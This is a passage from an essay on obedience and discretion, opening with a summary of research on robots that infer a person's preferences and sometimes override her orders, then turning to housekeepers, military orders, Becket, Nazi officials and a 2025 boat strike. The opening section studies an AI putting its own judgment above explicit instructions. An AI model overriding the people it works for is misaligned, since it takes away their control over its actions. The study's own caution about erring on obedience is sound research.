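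Inference can beat obedience because the best robot uses all her orders so far to work out the expected value of each available action, then takes the action with the highest. The action she has just ordered is one of those available, so the robot's choice can't have a lower expected value than her order, and Δ is never negative. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys her and Δ is zero. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns enough to correct some of them, and Δ becomes positive. A robot that always obeys gives up that benefit.

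Suppose an employer always prefers either beef or chicken, but writes down the wrong one in 20% of her weekly notes. Her new housekeeper has no idea which she prefers. After the first note, his best guess is whatever she wrote, which will be right 80% of the time. After three notes, he can go with the majority, which will be right 89.6% of the time. If she has asked for beef nine times and now asks for chicken, the odds are 65,536 to 1 that she prefers beef, so he should buy beef despite her latest note.

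The worse a superior is at writing notes, the more her subordinate can eventually gain by correcting them. But he will also take longer to learn what she likes, because bad notes are poor evidence of it. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features.

### The guest who doesn't eat beef

Suppose she asked for chicken because a guest is coming who doesn't eat beef. The housekeeper's odds of 65,536 to 1 are then worthless, because he calculated them without considering guests and assumed that a note asking for chicken could only be a mistake.

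Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error by removing features from the robot's model of the person. The robot then obeyed too little, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that did exactly what it was told. When they added features that she didn't care about, the robot obeyed somewhat more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. It is therefore safer for a subordinate to imagine too many reasons for an order than too few. This works for the robot because it drops a reason when her orders give no sign that it matters, which a nervous housekeeper may not do.

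Withheld context has the same effect as a missing feature. A patrol that has never considered peace talks will see an order to leave the enemy general alone as an obvious mistake. In the model, a robot won't follow an order if it can't find any set of preferences that would make that order the best choice.

Milli and colleagues also suggest how the robot might discover that its model of the person giving orders is missing something. It obeys the first ten or so orders. For each order separately, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely and checks whether acting on them would have led it to do what she ordered. If its model is good enough, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its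 model, and just as well when none were. Similarly, a new housekeeper who can't imagine why anyone would want half the things his employer asks for should doubt his understanding of her before he doubts her instructions.

The robot can also misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. If it thinks she is careless when she is careful, the theoretically optimal robot may override orders that were right. A simpler robot that always picks the preferences under which her orders were most likely avoids this problem, because its choices don't depend on this estimate. This is one reason Milli and colleagues think the theoretically optimal policy may not be the best one to use. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure they err on the side of obedience.

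In the model, the robot can't ask the person what she meant, and nobody else is relying on it to do as it was told. Both simplifications make departing from orders look better than it often is for human subordinates. On the other hand, the robot never knows anything about the situation that the person doesn't. Crassus's engineer knew more about timber than Crassus did, and a subordinate with knowledge like that may have a good reason to depart from an order even if his superior never makes slips. The proof also concerns only how much the person gets of what she wants, not whether a subordinate is entitled to overrule a decision she actually made.

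### How often would he have to be right?

Suppose a subordinate is considering a departure. If he is right, the superior gains *G* compared with what she would have got from the letter, and if he is wrong she loses *L*. If *q* is the chance that he is right, departing is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. This is positive only if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The accuracy he needs therefore depends only on the stakes. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last two rows use the earlier values for the housekeeper's note and the patrol.

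| Departure | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse waits ten minutes for the doctor instead of giving a double dose | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Any departure where the stakes are equal | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A housekeeper "corrects" the day on a note | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A patrol captures the enemy general | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Unless the patient was in immediate danger, even a slight suspicion that the dose was wrong justified waiting, so Hofling's nurses didn't need to be good at inferring what the doctor wanted. But an officer who was right about his superior's wishes only 34% of the time should depart from his orders only if success would gain nearly twice as much as failure would lose. If he was right 70% of the time, he could risk losing a little over twice what he might gain. Both figures come from military studies and should be applied this way only with caution,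 because Shattuck's officers could no longer follow their orders to the letter and Farrell's staff were only marking statements true or false.

If each departure from orders also does some harm by making orders less reliable, as Gellius's stricter wise men feared, the subordinate has to be right more often. Suppose a correct departure gains 10, a mistaken one loses 10, and every departure does an additional 2 of harm. He then has to be right 60% of the time to break even, instead of 50%.

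*q* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the cases where the subordinate departs from the order, and his judgment may be much worse in those cases than in general. Suppose an employer writes her housekeeper 100 notes. Five contain slips, and ten ask for something unusual for a reason he doesn't know. He reads the other 85 correctly. If he "corrects" everything that looks odd, he will fix the five slips but get the ten unusual requests wrong. He will have understood her 90 times out of 100, but only a third of his departures will have been right. If he had followed every note as written, she would have got what she wanted 95 times.

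A subordinate who can ask should be even more confident before departing from an order. Suppose a wrong choice does 10 units of harm whether he follows the order or departs from it, while asking does 1 unit of harm but always produces the right answer. He should then depart without asking only if he is more than 90% sure that departing is right. If he is less than 10% sure, he should follow the order, because asking is too unlikely to change his decision to be worth the trouble. In between, he should ask. If he couldn't ask, 50% would be enough to justify departing.

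A subordinate needs a record of his guesses to find out whether he is 90% accurate, because he can't tell from how sure he feels, as the confident staff in the multinational exercise showed. Shattuck proposed training that would provide such a record, in which a commander and his subordinates separately record their answers to the same surprise and then watch the recordings together. A housekeeper can do something similar by guessing what his employer will say each time before he asks her. Building a record takes time, though. Someone who is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 29 guesses in a row right, so it takes an unbroken run of about that length to be reasonably confident of doing better than 90%. If the housekeeper gets one doubtful note a week, he could manage this in seven months. A company commander may change jobs before he has had 29 surprises, and he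 can learn little from easy guesses in training about how well he will guess when it matters.

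## Who is responsible when an order was left open?

Even a subordinate with good judgement will sometimes misread an open order, and someone then has to answer for the mistake. The subordinate's usual defence is that the order left him no choice. Lord Lucan could not say this after Balaclava, because he had to decide which guns Raglan meant. He could say that the order was unclear and that the messenger had misled him, which may be good excuses for the choice he made.

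In this sense, a subordinate who is given discretion is responsible for how he uses it. A housekeeper told to buy beef at Store X on Monday is responsible for little more than making the trip, but one told to feed the children well for six months is responsible for what they eat. If a subordinate didn't notice that an order left him a choice, as Lucan perhaps didn't, it is fair to ask whether he should have.

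### Giving the order to himself

In *Military Responsibility*, the Israeli naval officer Ya'ari (1988) describes a patrol boat that sank in the Gulf of Suez one night in 1970 after its own ammunition exploded. The commander, L, and a crewman, R, were seriously hurt. Another crewman, B, had light wounds, and a fourth man had vanished. L ordered B to swim for shore and get help, but B refused to leave them. L then said that he himself was in good shape and could look after R until morning, and B set off half-heartedly. At seven o'clock a helicopter spotted the bodies of the other three. An hour later, rescuers found B still swimming and picked him up. L had apparently been in much worse condition than he admitted.

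B said afterwards that he had to "give that order to himself" by weighing the options L had weighed and seeing whether he reached the same conclusion. Ya'ari thinks every soldier must do something like this, because the war crimes trials after 1945 made soldiers accountable for the orders they carry out. An officer who gives an order transfers part of his responsibility to his men.

The word "transfers" is misleading, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, as when two nurses both fail to check a dose. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, a superior could shed it by giving vaguer orders, and a general who said only "do something about that hill" would be responsible for almost nothing. L was no less responsible for B's safety after B agreed to swim.

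Someone who reasonably relies on a false report isn't to blame for what it concealed. B made his own decision, but he based it on information that L had probably falsified to save one life out of three. B did not accept this as an excuse. In hospital he said that he had known L was lying and should have stayed, though it is hard to tell how much of this he knew in the water and how much he concluded later.

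A superior can mislead a subordinate without lying or blundering. Raglan could easily have written "the captured guns on the ridge," so he deserves blame for leaving that out. A commander who keeps peace talks secret has a good reason for his silence, and he isn't at fault for it if his patrol captures the enemy general. But he chose to run that risk and shouldn't punish the men as though they had known about the talks.

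### Henry II loses his temper

A superior can also leave an order open on purpose, to get something done without having ordered it. In December 1170 Henry II of England was in Normandy when he heard that Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, had taken action against bishops who had helped to crown Henry's son. Edward Grim, a clerk who was with Becket when he died, wrote that Henry complained about the miserable drones and traitors in his household who let a low-born cleric treat their lord with contempt. Grim was not in Normandy, so his report of Henry's words is second-hand. The version people usually quote, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?", dates from centuries later. Four of Henry's knights crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral.

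In Grim's version, the king complains about his courtiers but gives no order, so the knights had to decide for themselves what would satisfy him. They evidently considered options other than killing Becket, since they first demanded that he absolve the bishops and then tried to drag him out of the cathedral.

At Avranches in 1172 Henry swore that he had neither ordered nor wanted Becket's murder, but he admitted that his anger had prompted it and accepted a penance. If he was telling the truth, that seems a fair account of his share of the responsibility, because a king ought to be careful what he shouts in front of armed men who depend on his favour. If he wanted Becket dead and hinted so that he could deny it later, he was worse than a king who gives the order openly, because he also arranged for his knights to take the blame.

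The knights could have asked the king, "Do you want us to kill the archbishop?" He would have said no if he had only lost his temper, but if he meant it, he would have had to say yes and take responsibility for the decision, or refuse to answer. When a superior won't put a grave act into words, his subordinate has an excellent reason not to do it. Plenty of other hints are harmless, and an employer who remarks that the silver looks dull needn't spell out that she wants it polished.

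### Working towards the Führer

The historian Ian Kershaw took the title of his 1993 essay *Working Towards the Führer* from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a Nazi agriculture official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish. Kershaw uses the phrase to explain how German policy became steadily more radical even where Hitler gave few detailed orders. Officials competed for his approval by anticipating what he wanted, and it was usually safer to guess too harshly than to look half-hearted. If a leader promotes the official who guesses most harshly, policy can become harsher even when most officials guess moderately.

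Hitler told two regional party leaders in occupied Poland, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, to make their territories German within ten years, and let them know he would not ask about their methods. Forster reclassified large numbers of Poles as Germans with little checking. Greiser insisted on strict racial screening and complained about Forster to Himmler. Since the same instruction led to such different policies, neither man could claim that it had dictated his. Their freedom to choose did not make Hitler less responsible for what they did, because he set the aim and, by promising not to ask about their methods, told them in advance that he would not object to any.

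In form, this was close to mission command, but everything that makes mission command attractive depends on the result being worth having.

### When the subordinate understands too well

Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) reports on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. In the autumn of 1944 Himmler, who hoped to bargain with the Allies, ordered a halt. By Arendt's account Eichmann, then in Budapest, sabotaged the order as far as he dared because he believed it went against Hitler's will. She thought a perverted conscience drove him more than fanaticism did. Bettina Stangneth, who studied what Eichmann told fellow Nazis in Argentina after the war, found a much more committed antisemite than the man Arendt described.

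On either view, he set aside his superior's order so as to serve the intent of Hitler, who ranked above that superior, and he was probably right about what Hitler wanted. More people would have lived if he had followed the order to the letter. Arendt also quotes a rule by Hans Frank, the Nazi governor of occupied Poland, which tells people to act so that the Führer would approve if he knew. That is very close to Aristotle's advice to say what the legislator would have said, though Aristotle assumed a legislator who aims at justice.

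German judges also interpreted the law to serve the regime's aims. After the war the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch suggested that a belief in obeying any valid statute had left them defenceless against Nazi laws. Bernd Rüthers answered in *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* (1968) ("Unlimited Interpretation") that judges had readily reinterpreted older laws to suit those aims. They could interpret Nazi laws just as freely. In 1942 a Nuremberg court tried Leo Katzenberger, a Jewish businessman in his late sixties, for an alleged affair with a non-Jewish woman, which both denied. The race law allowed only a prison sentence, but the presiding judge, Oswald Rothaug, sentenced him to death by combining it with a decree against people who took advantage of the wartime blackout.

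So following a superior's intent is only as good as the intent. Following the letter doesn't solve this, since the letter of the race law was vicious too, but a wicked superior can do less harm when subordinates do only what he has written down. Neither Rothaug nor Eichmann could say that the wording had forced him to act as he did.

### The second strike

On 2 September 2025, American forces fired a missile at a speedboat in the Caribbean. The Trump administration said the eleven men aboard were smuggling drugs. Two survived and climbed onto the capsized hull. Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander of the operation, ordered a second strike, which killed them.

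Accounts of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders differ. The Washington Post's original story, which ran as the Daily Herald's *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*, reported that he gave a spoken directive and quoted a source as saying, "The order was to kill everybody." According to CBS News' *White House confirms second strike on alleged drug boat*, the Post also said that Bradley struck again to comply with that directive. Hegseth called the story fabricated. In *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*, Savage, Barnes and colleagues cite five officials who said that he had ordered a strike to kill the people on the boat and destroy the vessel and its cargo. The officials said that he had not specifically addressed what to do if the first missile did not accomplish all of this, and that he gave no further orders during the attack.

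Republican senator Tom Cotton said Bradley told lawmakers in December that he had received no order to kill them all or to give no quarter (Groves and Mascaro, 2025, *Navy admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill all' order from Hegseth*). After a briefing, Democratic representative Adam Smith summed up the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat."

The question of what to do with survivors may not have been left open, though. According to a source in ABC News' *New details emerge about controversial Sept. 2 strike on alleged drug boat* (2025), the Pentagon had rehearsed a plan for them. Forces would try to rescue people who were shipwrecked and out of the fight, but could strike again at anyone who contacted other traffickers or took hostile action. Hegseth had approved plans like this beforehand, according to a New York Times report relayed in Raw Story's *Explosive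 report reveals Hegseth's pre-approved order ahead of strike on boat survivors*. If so, Bradley had to decide whether these two men qualified for rescue.

ABC's source said that the men seemed to be salvaging drugs and might have been in contact with other boats, which made them "still in the fight". *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that they waved their arms and drifted for about 45 minutes, during which Bradley consulted his senior legal adviser. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking told Turse that Bradley did not interpret the waving as a "two-arm surrender". According to a lawmaker, Bradley said the adviser considered a second strike lawful, but her own account is not public.

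Lawmakers who saw the video described it differently. Cotton said he saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs so that they could "stay in the fight". Jim Himes, a Democratic representative, described two people "in clear distress, without any means of locomotion". One official told the Times that the military had intercepted a survivor's radio messages to traffickers, but Groves and Mascaro report that the men sent no distress call or other communication.

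Many legal experts reject the administration's claim that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The Pentagon's own manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of one that is clearly illegal, even in war. Two officials suggested that Bradley was aiming at the boat and its cargo. Geoffrey Corn, formerly the army's senior adviser on the law of war, told Savage and colleagues that he thought the whole attack was illegal. He said an order to finish off the survivors would be plainly criminal even in a real war, but an order to finish destroying the vessel would be more complicated.

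Hegseth said he watched the first strike live, went to his next meeting and learned of the second one later. He also said Bradley had made the right decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as saying that, for the first few strikes, a leader would "want to own that responsibility". President Trump said he "wouldn't have wanted" a second strike. Hegseth is answerable for standing by the decision, but his approval after the event can't show that his order required it. Bradley's reported defence is that he judged the men to be a continuing threat, so it depends on whether he had good grounds for that judgement.

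Later inquiries have settled little in public. In December 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes", and his counterpart in the House also ended his inquiry, the Daily Herald reported. Democrats reached a different conclusion after their last briefing, according to NOTUS. When Bradley briefed lawmakers that month, they saw the video but not the written orders. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of the campaign's targeting process, but Newsday (2026) reports that the review will not examine whether the strikes were legal.

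In November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, which stalled them for now (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). One article accused him of extrajudicial killings over the boat strikes. He replied that every operation had been lawful (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). Smith, who is about to take over the House Armed Services Committee, has promised a new investigation. No public finding has yet established exactly what Hegseth ordered or whether the two men were still a threat.

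### The same decision with two results

Suppose two officers leave Hill 101 for Hill 102 on the same evidence. One captures the enemy, and the other leads his men into their own side's artillery fire because headquarters had rescheduled it to start ten minutes earlier without telling him. Most armies would treat the two officers very differently, though they made the same decision.

Philosophers call this *moral luck*, after two papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel points out that we think people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame a careless driver much more if a child happens to run into the road than if the road is empty. Gellius's stricter wise men were similarly inconsistent, because they thanked the gods when a subordinate succeeded but blamed him when he failed.

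One reply is that results change what a person owes more than they change how much he is to blame. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. Similarly, the unlucky officer owes the dead men's families an explanation that the lucky officer doesn't owe anyone, and he should expect the deaths to keep troubling him. None of this makes his decision worse than the lucky officer's.

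People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), asked participants to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to give a man with a heart condition an operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants had all the information the doctor had. They still rated the decision higher when the patient lived, even though most of them thought the outcome shouldn't count.

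Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) measured the effect of hindsight by asking people about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay, but 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not paying. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

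A bad result can still be fair evidence of a bad decision when a reviewer knows nothing else. Suppose half of all departures from orders are careful and fail 10% of the time, while the rest are careless and fail 50% of the time. When one fails, the chance that it was careless rises from 50% to about 83%. But one failure in six comes from a careful officer, so the reviewer needs to look at what the officer knew. Once she has the radio log and the maps, she learns much less from the result.

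### What the next officer learns

How reviewers treat one officer affects what others do. Suppose ten officers recklessly depart from their orders in the same way, and it works for six of them. If reviewers judge by results, the army promotes those six, who will teach their juniors to do the same.

Judging an officer by his sincerity has a different fault. If he can expect forgiveness for acting on any honest belief, he has a reason not to ask questions that might cast doubt on it. He may also convince himself of whatever is convenient.

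Reviewers would do better to ask what the subordinate could reasonably have known, including what he could have found out by asking. This standard encourages people to look, to ask when there is time, and to record their reasons before they know the outcome. It won't work perfectly, because hindsight affects reviewers even when they try to resist it. Having someone who doesn't know the outcome assess the evidence first could help, though that is hardly possible after an event as widely known as the sinking of a battleship. The institution also has to apply the same standard when it makes decisions about careers. Courts cleared Troubridge and declined to blame Markham, but other officers could see that both men's careers suffered.

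The same standard should apply to subordinates who do exactly as they are told. If a review examines only departures from orders, a captain can see a collision coming and avoid blame by obeying. The standard should also apply to superiors, because if the last person to interpret an order takes all the blame, the people above him learn that vague orders protect them. A review can then lead to clearer orders. After the September strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, military planners put more emphasis on rescuing survivors, though it is unclear who directed the change. On 16 October American forces hit another vessel, and a helicopter picked up the two survivors. ABC's source said that their vessel had sunk and they were on a life raft, away from any drugs, so they may have been treated differently because the facts were different and not because the orders had changed.
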